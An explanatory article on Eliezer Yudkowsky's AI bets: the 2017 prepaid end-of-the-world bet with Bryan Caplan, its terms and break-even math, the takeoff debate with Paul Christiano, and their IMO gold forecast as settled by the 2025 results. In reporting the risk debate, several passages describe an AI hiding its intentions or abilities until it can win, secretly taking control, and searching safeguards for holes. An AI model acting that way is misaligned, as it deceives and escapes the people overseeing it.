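# Eliezer Yudkowsky's Bets on AI with Bryan Caplan and Paul Christiano

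## The people, their disagreements, and how a bet can test a belief

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made two public bets about artificial intelligence. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Neither man stated a probability. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano an 8% chance, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They staked no money on the outcome. An AI reached that level in July 2025.

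MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Yudkowsky is its best-known writer. He is confident about how AI development will end but unsure what will happen along the way. In a 2021 online discussion, he wrote that, apart from obvious cases, he could not easily find AI events in the next five years that he considered more than 75% likely. People still disagree about how accurate his earlier predictions have been.

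Christiano worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He prefers to forecast by extending measured trends, and he is more willing than Yudkowsky to make numerical predictions about the near future. He also knew the Olympiad firsthand from being there in 2008.

### Caplan's betting norm

Caplan, who teaches at George Mason University, thinks people who make public claims should be willing to bet on them. His "Bettor's Oath" commits him to bet on his words when challenged, or else to refine or retract them. His reasons, given in *The Silence of the Bets* (2013), are that bets bring out what people really think and help settle who is right. The forecasting site Metaculus reprinted the oath when it opened a series of questions on his bets.

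The case for betting is weaker when the bet is meant to test sincerity. Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Caplan's, objected that a duty to bet would act as a tax on ideas. Caplan answered in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. That may answer Cowen, but it doesn't address a simpler objection from a writer at the economics site Econlib, that people turn down bets for many reasons besides the fear of losing. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't believe what they say.

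Caplan wrote in *What a Bet Shows* (2017) that winning one bet only slightly raises the probability that the winner has better judgment, much as winning one tennis match only slightly raises the probability that a player is better. A long record is more like a ranking. Caplan's own record was 23 wins and no losses, according to Econlib's *I Win My Education Bet with David Henderson* (2022). If those bets had been independent coin flips, the chance of winning all 23 would be about one in 8.4 million. But a bettor who sought out opponents with extreme views, and so had a 95% chance of winning each bet, would win all 23 about 31% of the time. A count of wins leaves out the odds, so it can't distinguish foresight from skill at finding overconfident opponents.

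*The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) described a public database that uses AI to collect and score old predictions. The database ranked Tabarrok, who is a George Mason economist like Caplan, first among individuals. Caplan was more accurate but had made fewer predictions. Tabarrok advised treating the numbers with some caution because the AI sometimes counts remarks about current events as predictions.

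Caplan's judgment has looked worse on AI. In *AI Bet!*, published in early 2023, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. ChatGPT had just earned a D on his labor economics midterm, and he bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that no AI would get A's on five of six such exams by January 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reported with "no small dismay" that this was an A and would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

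### Caplan and Yudkowsky in 2016

The two men had argued about AI in March 2016, ten months before they bet. Caplan had named several disaster scenarios that he thought unlikely, and he asked people who lost sleep over just one of them what made it so much more compelling than the rest. Yudkowsky replied with a chain of claims and asked which of them Caplan denied:

1. A mind can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, so a clever AI is not automatically a kind one (the "orthogonality thesis").
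2. Almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources, improve itself and hide its intentions until it is nearly certain to win ("instrumental convergence").
3. AIs may gain ability very rapidly, or end up far more capable than people, or both.
4. Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem that somebody has to solve.

He also gave reasons to expect the problem to be hard. Engineers have to get a space probe right before launch because nobody can repair it afterward, and he thought the same would be true of a sufficiently superhuman AI. He compared the work to cryptography too, because if the developers made a mistake, a powerful intelligence might search their safeguards for holes.

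In *So Far*, Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and fully accepted instrumental convergence. He doubted that AI's abilities would grow rapidly, siding with Robin Hanson, an economist who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008 and expected AI to change the world over decades, as industrialization had. Caplan said he would be grateful to have self-driving cars within ten years. He also thought Yudkowsky's conclusion did not follow, since humans are not automatically nice either. In his view, Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and this scared him no more than un-nice governments already did.

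Much of this disagreement is about which evidence should count most. Caplan relies on base rates from past technologies, which mostly disappointed their enthusiasts but did good overall. Yudkowsky agreed that the record was good but argued that a known mechanism should override a trend. If telescopes showed an asteroid on course for Earth, centuries of rising living standards would be no comfort. The comparison works only for someone who already trusts the mechanism Yudkowsky proposed, though, and Caplan had rejected a central part of it.

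Caplan also complained that Yudkowsky had written of a "possibility" of rapid gains, a word that fits any outcome. He wanted an unconditional probability with a time frame. Their bet the following January set a time frame but no probability. Caplan called the worry "fanciful" when he announced the bet in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and he was still scoffing at it nine years later in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026).

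### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

Christiano takes the danger seriously but disagrees with Yudkowsky about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, he revived parts of Hanson's case for gradual change and made a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), put the current doubling time at about 25 years. Christiano therefore expects annual growth to rise from roughly 3% to about 19%, and to stay there long enough for everyone to notice, before it reaches 100%. He calls this a "slow" takeoff, and it would leave time to test weaker systems and get governments involved.

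Christiano is a gradualist only in comparison with Yudkowsky. Alexander reported that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, and Christiano himself put it at 30% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022.

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an extremely impressive AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. That value attracts investment, which closes the gaps between successive systems. He attributed the jump from earlier Go software to DeepMind's AlphaGo to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. With trillions of dollars going into AI, he expected few such jumps.

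Yudkowsky thinks in terms of thresholds. In a nuclear pile, a chain reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last and runs away if it is 1.001 times the size, although the two piles are nearly identical. His favourite example is the step from chimpanzees to humans, where a modest change in brains led to nuclear plants and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so an easy improvement could go unused for a long time, whereas companies look for every improvement that makes AI more useful. Yudkowsky answered that a small change did have enormous effects in human evolution, so such changes exist. That seems right, but it shows only that a jump is possible. An industry looking hard for useful gains might still go through the intermediate steps first. Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee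 case should not count for much.

Yudkowsky also doubted that smooth technical progress would show up in economic statistics, because regulators can hold back self-driving cars for years and a hostile AI might conceal its abilities. He told Christiano he expected growth to continue at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

This made it very hard to find something to bet on, because the two forecasts describe much the same world until the end. The men spent much of an online conversation in September 2021 trying. Christiano forecast that the value of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two. Christiano protested that someone who wants to say later that events proved him right has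 to say beforehand what he expects. A person can coherently believe that the outcome is easier to foresee than the path to it, but he then gives critics few chances to show he is wrong before the end. Two months later, the men found a question about the Olympiad on which their numerical forecasts differed.

### The Olympiad and the forecasting sites

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Each country sends up to six, who compete individually. They have 4.5 hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Graders mark each written proof from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. Epoch AI explained before the 2025 contest that a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. Each day typically has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, and very few contestants solve the hard ones, numbers 3 and 6.

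The medal cutoffs change from year to year because gold goes to roughly the top 8% of contestants, silver to the next 16% and bronze to the next 24%. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025, and the other seven years required five. The bar for an AI therefore depends on how hard the few hundred human contestants found that year's problems. An AI that is good at geometry could reach gold one year and miss it the next with no change in its ability.

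Two websites provide outside forecasts to compare with the bettors' own. Metaculus combines probabilities that its users enter without staking anything. Its question on Christiano's version of slow takeoff stood at 69% when Alexander wrote, having fallen about four points after the debate. Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money. If a share pays one unit when an event happens, and traders will buy and sell it at 0.40, the market probability is 40%. Such prices can be wrong on distant questions, because a trader who corrects one may have to wait years for the payoff. Commenters on Christiano's post raised this problem about a Manifold market on the IMO. Both sites also depend heavily on resolution, the decision under stated criteria about whether an event happened. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complained of games over those criteria.

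### From odds to a probability

Suppose Ann risks *a* dollars to win *b* dollars if some event happens. If the event has probability *p*, her average gain is

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *a*

and this comes to zero when

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

A bettor's break-even probability is the amount she risks divided by the total stakes. If Ann risks $30 to win $10, it is 30/40, or 75%. Assuming both bettors care only about the money, Ann's willingness to bet implies that she puts the event's probability above 75%, and her opponent's willingness implies that he puts it below. We can't tell from the odds how far above 75% Ann's estimate is, so it might be 76% or 99%.

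The formula works when both sides pay after the outcome and the winner is alive to collect. Caplan paid in 2017 and can be repaid in 2030 only if the world survives, so the bet's two-for-one terms do not convert as directly into a probability.

### Comparing two forecasters

When two people have stated probabilities, an observer can compare them without any stakes. Take the probability that each gave to what actually happened, divide one by the other, and take the logarithm to base 2:

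credit to A over B, in bits = log₂(A's probability / B's probability).

Suppose A gives rain tomorrow a 50% chance and B gives it 25%. If it rains, the ratio of A's probability to B's is 2, and A gains one bit. If it stays dry, the ratio uses the chances they gave to a dry day, 50% and 75%. It is then 2/3, its base-2 logarithm is about −0.58, and B gains 0.58 bits. Christiano calls this quantity "epistemic credit". Each bit A gains doubles the weight an observer gives to A relative to B, so someone who began by trusting them equally would move to 2 to 1 in A's favour after rain, and to 1.5 to 1 in B's favour after a dry day. This is Bayes' rule, with the two forecasters in place of two hypotheses.

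The two possible rewards grow more lopsided as the event gets less likely. With forecasts of 2% and 1%, the higher forecaster still gains a full bit if the event happens, but loses only about 0.015 bits if it doesn't. This is fair, since a rare large gain has to make up for many small losses, but it can make a single surprising event look more decisive than it is.

Bits from unrelated questions add up, which makes Caplan's point about tennis rankings precise. Suppose A and B faced a long series of questions like the one about rain, always at 50% against 25%, and A's figure was correct every time. A would gain about 0.21 bits per question on average, so after around 32 questions an observer who started out neutral should favour A by about 100 to 1.

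## The 2017 bet with Caplan on the end of the world before 2030

Yudkowsky drafted the terms of the bet, and Caplan (2017) published them after sending him $100 by PayPal. The deadline is midnight GMT at the start of 1 January 2030, and they use the US consumer price index to adjust the $200 for inflation. If the index disappears, changes or goes "totally bogus", they will agree on another one or ask a third party, so that Caplan still gets back twice what he paid.

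### What counts as the end of the world

Under the bet, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. It has ended if none are and artificial general intelligence (AGI) outside human control is diverting most of humanity's "cosmic endowment" to things of little humane value. The endowment is everything in the universe that people and their descendants might one day have used. Yudkowsky wrote that he actually cared about the fate of this endowment, whereas he thought Caplan's prediction was about survivors.

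In doubtful cases, a third party acceptable to both men decides, based mainly on what is happening to the endowment. Caplan wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, but Yudkowsky wins if somebody builds an AGI and turns it loose because they think it is a great idea. Yudkowsky said the second case would not surprise him.

The rules give these results in some hard cases:

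| Situation on 1 January 2030 | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI has taken over but left some people alive on Earth | Caplan | Biological humans remain on the surface |
| A nuclear war has killed most people, whoever or whatever started it | Caplan | Biological humans remain on the surface |
| A nuclear war in which AI played no part has killed everyone | Caplan, who cannot collect | Nonaligned AI was not the cause |
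| An uncontrolled AI has started a nuclear war that killed everyone and destroyed the AI too | Unclear | Nobody is left, but nothing is diverting the endowment |
| An uncontrolled AI rules the Earth, and the only survivors are in bunkers or in orbit | Probably Yudkowsky | Only people on the surface count |
| A friendly AI has moved every human mind onto computers | Probably Caplan | No biological humans are left, but the endowment is going to humane ends |
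| An AI has secretly taken control, and life looks normal | Caplan | Both men agreed to ignore deception by an AGI |

The rule about survivors strongly favors Caplan. Mark Bahner, a commenter on the post, pointed out that even a nuclear war started by an AI would not count as the end of the world under the bet's terms, and he thought Caplan was taking easy money. Yudkowsky could be right that people will lose control of the future to AI and still lose the bet if the AI spared a few thousand of them or waited until February 2030.

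The rules about causes hardly affect the payout. If anyone is alive on the Earth's surface to ask for payment, Caplan has won. If everyone is dead, nobody can collect. Caplan said he would happily have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. If Caplan dies before 2030, his heirs collect. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes over the debt if that heir inherited more than $200 from him.

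### Why the optimist pays first

If a bet on the end of the world is settled afterward, the pessimist pays if the world survives and collects nothing if it ends, so no odds could make the bet worth taking for him. In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays at the start, so the pessimist gets the money whether or not he turns out to be right.

Because repayment comes so much later, the bet is also a kind of loan. Money that doubles in 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year, so Caplan could have done just as well with a safe investment paying a real (after-inflation) interest rate of 5.5%. He called the deal primarily a bet that real rates would stay below that level. He thought rates that high were highly unlikely, but still "vastly more likely" than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

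### The break-even probability

Suppose a pessimist takes Yudkowsky's side only to make money. He thinks doom before 2030 has probability *p*, and he discounts future money at a real rate of *r* a year. He gets $100 now and has a 1 − *p* chance of having to repay $200 in 13 years. In today's money, the expected repayment is

(1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)¹³

and this equals the $100 he received when

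*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2.

If *r* is zero, the break-even probability is 50%. It falls to about 35% at a real rate of 2%, 17% at 4%, and roughly zero at 5.5%. Someone who would otherwise have to borrow at more than 5.5% above inflation would gain from taking Yudkowsky's side of the bet even if they thought doom was impossible.

These figures also assume that the pessimist gets $100 worth of benefit from the money before the world ends. If he saves the money instead, the end of the world wipes out both his savings and his debt, and he gains only if the world survives and his savings have more than doubled. Whether he should take the bet then doesn't depend on *p*.

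### Why Yudkowsky took it

Yudkowsky explained how the bet came about in a comment under Caplan's post. In 2016 he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars each, one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and the other against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Both times he was on the same side as the "superforecasters" of the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that identified unusually accurate forecasters. Caplan had meanwhile won all his bets, including one that Trump would not concede the election by a particular Saturday. Yudkowsky decided to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" and his own "amazing bet-losing ability" by having Caplan bet on the survival of the world. He made it a term of the bet that Caplan's announcement mention this plan.

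Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", meaning a firm belief about how likely doom was, but he allowed that people might infer something from the date. When he jokingly imagined what he could gain from Caplan's winning streak, survival until 2030 felt like the most he could reasonably ask for. That suggests he was uneasy about the 2020s, though it doesn't show how uneasy he was.

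Another commenter, Kevin Dick, guessed that Yudkowsky was buying cheap insurance, on the minuscule chance that Caplan's luck really would protect the world. Yudkowsky's own account reads more like a joke. He wants to lose, but this alone would not change which odds are fair, because the $200 does not affect whether the world ends. But he also had other reasons to bet. If the joke and the publicity were worth $100 or so to him, he could have accepted these terms at almost any probability of doom, so the 35% figure is no guide to what he believed.

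### Loans, default and small stakes

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on the post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He suggested that the difference was that two prominent intellectuals were going on record in a way that people would notice. That seems right, and it means that they were mainly staking their reputations. As a loan, the deal gave Yudkowsky no special advantage. Someone who borrows $100 at 6% interest for 13 years repays $213, while the $200 in 2017 dollars that Yudkowsky would owe will come to about $259 in 2030 if prices rise by 2% a year.

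Caplan also runs the ordinary lender's risk that the borrower won't pay. Ted Sanders, another commenter, thought the most important question was whether both men or their estates would remember the bet and bother to settle it. The bet is probably still a good deal for Caplan despite this risk. Invested elsewhere at a real rate of 2%, his $100 would have grown to about $129, so if the world survives, he needs only a 65% chance of repayment to break even.

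A more common complaint was that the sum is tiny. Silas Barta, another commenter on the post, mocked the idea of proving one's sincerity about weighty matters with a trivial amount of money. Vasco Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024) describes a larger bet, modelled on Caplan's, with Colbourn, an investor in start-ups. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom, while Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation.

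Colbourn offered to bet as much as $250,000, and several people were interested, but guaranteeing the payment proved difficult. He had heard that a contract with his house as collateral would probably be unenforceable. Even if it were enforceable, the collateral an optimist would want for a large bet would remove the pessimist's financial reason to make it. If Colbourn has to lock away €20,000 to secure a bet that brings in €10,000, he has €10,000 less to spend before the deadline than if he had never bet. Another commenter attributed a similar objection to Yudkowsky. Two well-known people can rely on each other's reputations instead of collateral, at least for $100.

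Zach Stein-Perlman argued in the same discussion that Colbourn would have done better to borrow 10,000, give it to PauseAI and pay back about 15,000 four years later. Colbourn answered that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He also said that he made the bet mainly to signal how serious he was. Grilo reckoned that, even by Colbourn's own estimate of the risk, the bet would lose him a little money on average.

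### Should people who expect doom borrow heavily?

Caplan has used the comparison with loans to argue against the pessimists. He wrote in 2026 that if they took their own view seriously, they would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their final years, but that he had never met one who claimed to be doing so.

In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that a person who knew for certain that the world would end in 2030 should not bother saving for retirement. He said he would go further only if the time left looked "even blatantly shorter" than it did then, lenders offered long-term loans, and there was something useful to do with the money.

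The second condition is a serious obstacle, because few lenders will give anyone a large unsecured loan for 13 years. A person can also be nearly sure that AI will kill everyone eventually but give it only a 20% chance of happening before 2030, which leaves an 80% chance of facing the debt. Caplan's challenge has more force against someone who expects doom within two or three years, has good credit and thinks that money could do a lot of good now. Even that person might choose not to borrow only because they want to avoid financial ruin if the world survives.

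In those comments, Yudkowsky mainly discussed whether financial markets could reveal the probability of doom. He was replying to an essay that used interest rates to argue that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. A trader who foresees a pandemic profits once everyone else notices it, but Yudkowsky argued that with AI doom "the bets never pay out", because people will not all agree that they are about to die early enough for the trader to collect and spend the winnings. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, another reply to the essay, adds that money would lose most of its value to a trader whom AI had made extremely rich.

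Caplan's design avoids Yudkowsky's objection because the pessimist gets the money at the start. But if AI makes everyone wealthy before 2030, the $200 will be easy to repay, so someone who expects either doom or great wealth could sensibly take the pessimist's side at a lower probability of doom than the formula gives.

### The 2026 bet with Colbourn and other designs

Nobody else tried to make the same bet with Caplan for nine years. In the first half of 2026, Colbourn accepted the 2017 terms with a larger stake. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 1 January 2030.

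The deadline is the same but much closer. Caplan had announced the bet by early June, so his money will double in 3.6 to 4 years, a real return of 19% to 21% a year, compared with 5.5% on the bet with Yudkowsky. At a real interest rate of 2%, Colbourn's break-even probability is about 46%, against 35% for Yudkowsky in 2017. Interest therefore explains much less of this bet, although Colbourn's wish to send a signal may explain a good deal. Caplan considered it a far better deal for himself than the first one. He added that pessimists ought to think the reverse, because AI had advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected. As of December 2026, both of Caplan's end-of-the-world bets are still open.

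Yudkowsky may have revealed more in a smaller bet. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post, under the name entirelyuseless, reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, he breaks even on average if the chance of that outcome is 1%. He owes nothing if nobody ever builds such an AI, so the bet mainly reflects how dangerous he thought one would be and has little to do with when it might arrive.

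Caplan has also made a bet that can pay out without extinction, so neither side had to prepay. He sets out the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if world output in any year by the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays Caplan $1,000, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six.

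## The IMO forecast with Christiano and how it was settled in 2025

The Olympiad forecasts came from a written exchange in November 2021. Yudkowsky thought theorem-proving software had a lot of room to improve. The existing methods looked odd to him, and he suspected the field lacked one key idea, as Go programs had before AlphaGo. He "would not be surprised at all" if shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 were followed by an AI winning the IMO Grand Challenge in 2024. The Grand Challenge was a public challenge to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the IMO.

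Christiano answered that he gave a win in 2024 about a 1% chance, or perhaps less. He also wanted a number from Yudkowsky, because if it was only 2%, they would do better to discuss something else.

Another participant pointed out that Metaculus gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being solved by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied that his probability was at least 16%. He later described this as looking at a Metaculus forecast, thinking "lol wut" and doubling it. He also said he would have to look into it before saying how far above 16% he would go.

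### How Christiano got from 1% to 8%

Christiano soon raised his forecast for 2024 from 1% to about 2%, and then gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. He had no trend to extrapolate, since few people had worked on theorem proving and little money had gone into it. A large company could easily spend a thousand times more.

Yudkowsky asked how anyone could rule out an event four years ahead, since in his experience people could do this reliably for only about two years. He had once asked a gathering of AI luminaries to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one answered, naming a test in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. AI passed it in the third year. Christiano said that how far ahead he could predict depended on how long and robust the trend was, and that he would become less confident as AI came closer to gold. That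 was a reasonable answer, but his 4% estimate still rested mainly on his memory of how hard the problems were in 2008.

He then went through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive theorem prover would do in each. He found that four complete solutions had been enough for gold in four of the ten years, more often than he had assumed, and in those years an AI could skip the two hardest problems. He thought the prover would probably miss gold in four of the years and would find it tough but possible in another four. He could picture it winning gold in 2011 and 2015. Developers could also keep entering every summer until an easy year came along. He wrote, "Overall I'm feeling bad about my 4%."

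Christiano raised his forecast for an AI winning gold to 8%. He kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, which was closer to what he doubted. To avoid arguments about which problem was hardest, he set a rule in advance. It would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In those cases it would be problem 3. Mechanical methods can often solve geometry and some kinds of algebra, but he expected the less standard combinatorics problems to be very hard for machines.

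He also guessed that a win might start with a serious attempt by DeepMind or OpenAI, which he thought would probably earn at least an honourable mention and might earn a bronze. The publicity could then motivate a larger effort that would win. This is roughly what happened, except that the first serious attempt reached silver.

All these revisions came within about a week, without any new AI result. Christiano later called his early numbers a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks are in one's own field. He added that his claim was more likely to be wrong because Yudkowsky had picked it out as the one he disagreed with most.

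### The published forecasts

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved two IMO problems. In response, Christiano published both men's forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and gave Yudkowsky a few weeks to change his. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated his forecast of "at least 16%" as exactly 16%. The two had also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

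Some readers thought Christiano had set the 8% and the 4% too close together. A former IMO silver medallist, who had recently served on the jury of a harder contest, pointed to 2015. The five easiest problems that year were two geometry problems, an easy combinatorics problem, and two problems of standard types in number theory and algebra. A specialised program might have scored 35 points on them without coming close to solving problem 6. Another reader thought solving the hardest problem was the more likely of the two outcomes, because Christiano's rule might select a problem that is hard for people but trivial for software. A program with the right tool can prove problem 3 from 2005 in one line. Christiano found both objections plausible but did not change his numbers.

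### Two definitions of success

The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky dismissed this as a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said his forecast was about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". He suggested that someone could show this by, for example, testing an AI on past IMO problems it had not seen in training. Christiano didn't care about open source either, but his 8% was for an AI that existed before one of the contests and could win gold at it within the time limits. An AI completed in November 2025 that did very well on old problems would have proved Yudkowsky right, but it would not have counted toward Christiano's forecast.

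The gap worried people who had bet on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold market about the two forecasts. Its creator had promised to resolve it YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and he confirmed that he would do so even if the other man disagreed. Meeting the looser definition might therefore have been enough for a YES.

Christiano addressed the problem in a long comment on the market before the 2025 contest. He said he would have given about 10%, instead of 8%, if developers could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of that year. He would have given a far higher probability if they could attempt any past contest at any time, but he thought this was "obviously not what we had in mind". That condition is fairly close to what Yudkowsky had written in 2021, however. Yudkowsky's 16% was originally for an easier event than Christiano's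 8%, and he might have given the harder one a lower probability. But Christiano had published the stricter version in 2022 and invited corrections, and Yudkowsky commented on the post without offering one.

### Christiano's criteria

Christiano said in the same comment that he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems for gold. His main conditions were these:

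- Only complete solutions count, with no partial credit, though he would not quibble over whether a proof deserved 6 points or 7.
- The AI has 4.5 hours for each day's three problems.
- It can write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. People may translate the problems into a formal language, as long as the translation would not make them meaningfully easier for a human contestant.
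- The developers choose their software, settings and hardware beforehand and do not adjust anything after seeing the problems.
- A developer cannot make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. It can divide its computing power among a hundred approaches and use an automatic rule to choose between them.
- Any number of companies can try, and a single success is enough.

He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He would also give the developers the benefit of the doubt if the attempt took place within a week of the contest and nothing clearly suggested that they had adjusted the system after a failure. These terms were generous to the person betting on success, since an outsider could not check most of the conditions and would have to trust the developers.

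### The silver-level result in 2024

DeepMind had come close to a gold medal a year earlier with two systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 specialised in geometry. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that together they solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points, one below the gold cutoff.

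The result did not count for several reasons. It was a silver, and Christiano had said in 2022 that a silver or bronze would earn Yudkowsky no credit. The systems scored 28, one point short of gold, but Christiano's rules gave no partial credit, so they needed to solve another whole problem and score 35. They also took up to three days on some problems. Staff had translated the problems into formal language by hand, which Christiano's conditions allowed.

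AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed, but this did not count against Christiano's 4% forecast. His rule made problem 3 the "hardest" that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Neither system solved problem 3 or the other combinatorics problem. The choice of problem made no difference in the end, because any solution also had to fit within the contest's time limits.

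Christiano thought the 2024 result matched his expectations about which kinds of problem AI would solve first. He estimated that an AI with those skills would win gold in 10% to 20% of years. If the years are independent, his estimate implies a 34% to 59% chance that such an AI would win at least one gold in four contests. His 8% forecast therefore depended largely on whether anyone would build such an AI in time and make it fast enough.

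### The two golds of July 2025

The 2025 contest took place in Australia on 15 and 16 July. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same for a version of its Gemini model. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold.

| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
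|---|---|---|---|
| Score and gold cutoff | 28, cutoff 29 | 35, cutoff 35 | 35, cutoff 35 |
| Problems solved | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Form of the problems | Formal, translated by hand | Official wording | Official wording |
| Graders | Two mathematicians, both former IMO gold medallists | Three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators |
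| "Hardest" problem under Christiano's rule | Problem 3, not solved | Problem 6, not solved | Problem 6, not solved |

OpenAI arranged its own grading. Alexander Wei, who led the work, wrote that three former medallists had marked each proof independently and then agreed on the scores. In the same announcement, reprinted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), he said the model used no tools or internet access and produced no solution to problem 6. A commenter there suspected that fairer judges might have taken off enough points to put the model just below gold, which would have required only one point because its score was exactly at the cutoff.

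DeepMind's result makes this doubt much less important for the forecast. IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the standards they use for students, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, note that the IMO checked only the answers, not the system or how DeepMind ran it. They also disclose that DeepMind gave the model high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, along with general hints on how to approach IMO problems. Christiano's criteria did not rule out this kind of preparation.

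The 2025 problems were favourable to AI. More than 15% of contestants solved problem 3, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, while problem 6 was much harder than anything it had managed. Christiano had worried in 2021 about this kind of luck, but he had expected it to involve a specialised theorem prover winning in a year when four solutions were enough. The winners were language models writing ordinary prose, in a year that required five.

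### Tao's caution

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against reading too much into such scores. He asked people to imagine a student team whose leader gave the students several days per problem, let them work together, hinted at promising approaches, or submitted only the best of six attempts. The leader could also quietly withdraw the team if none of the attempts was good. Students who might not reach even bronze under normal conditions could then reliably reach gold. Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported AI result unless the developers had disclosed their methods before the contest, and he stressed that he did not have a particular result in mind.

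Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). He accepted Tao's objections but thought they mattered mainly for comparing one AI with another. He argued that 99.99% of high school students would still almost always score zero if given nearly all the advantages Tao described. He also thought it fair for an AI to pursue many lines of thought at once, because it can do the same in practical use.

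Both seem right about different questions. Tao's point undermines the claim that the models are as good as a student with a gold medal, because nobody outside the companies knew how much computing power the models had used or how many attempts they had made. The forecast was about whether an AI could win gold at all within the time limit, and Christiano had explicitly allowed several of the things on Tao's list, including parallel attempts with automatic selection. He had also let any number of companies try, so it did not matter if some failed and kept quiet. The remaining risk is that a company broke his rule against repeating the whole contest and reporting the best run. Neither company published enough detail to rule this out, but both announced their results within a week of the contest, and Christiano had said he would generally trust companies not to have adjusted their systems in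 that period.

### The settlement

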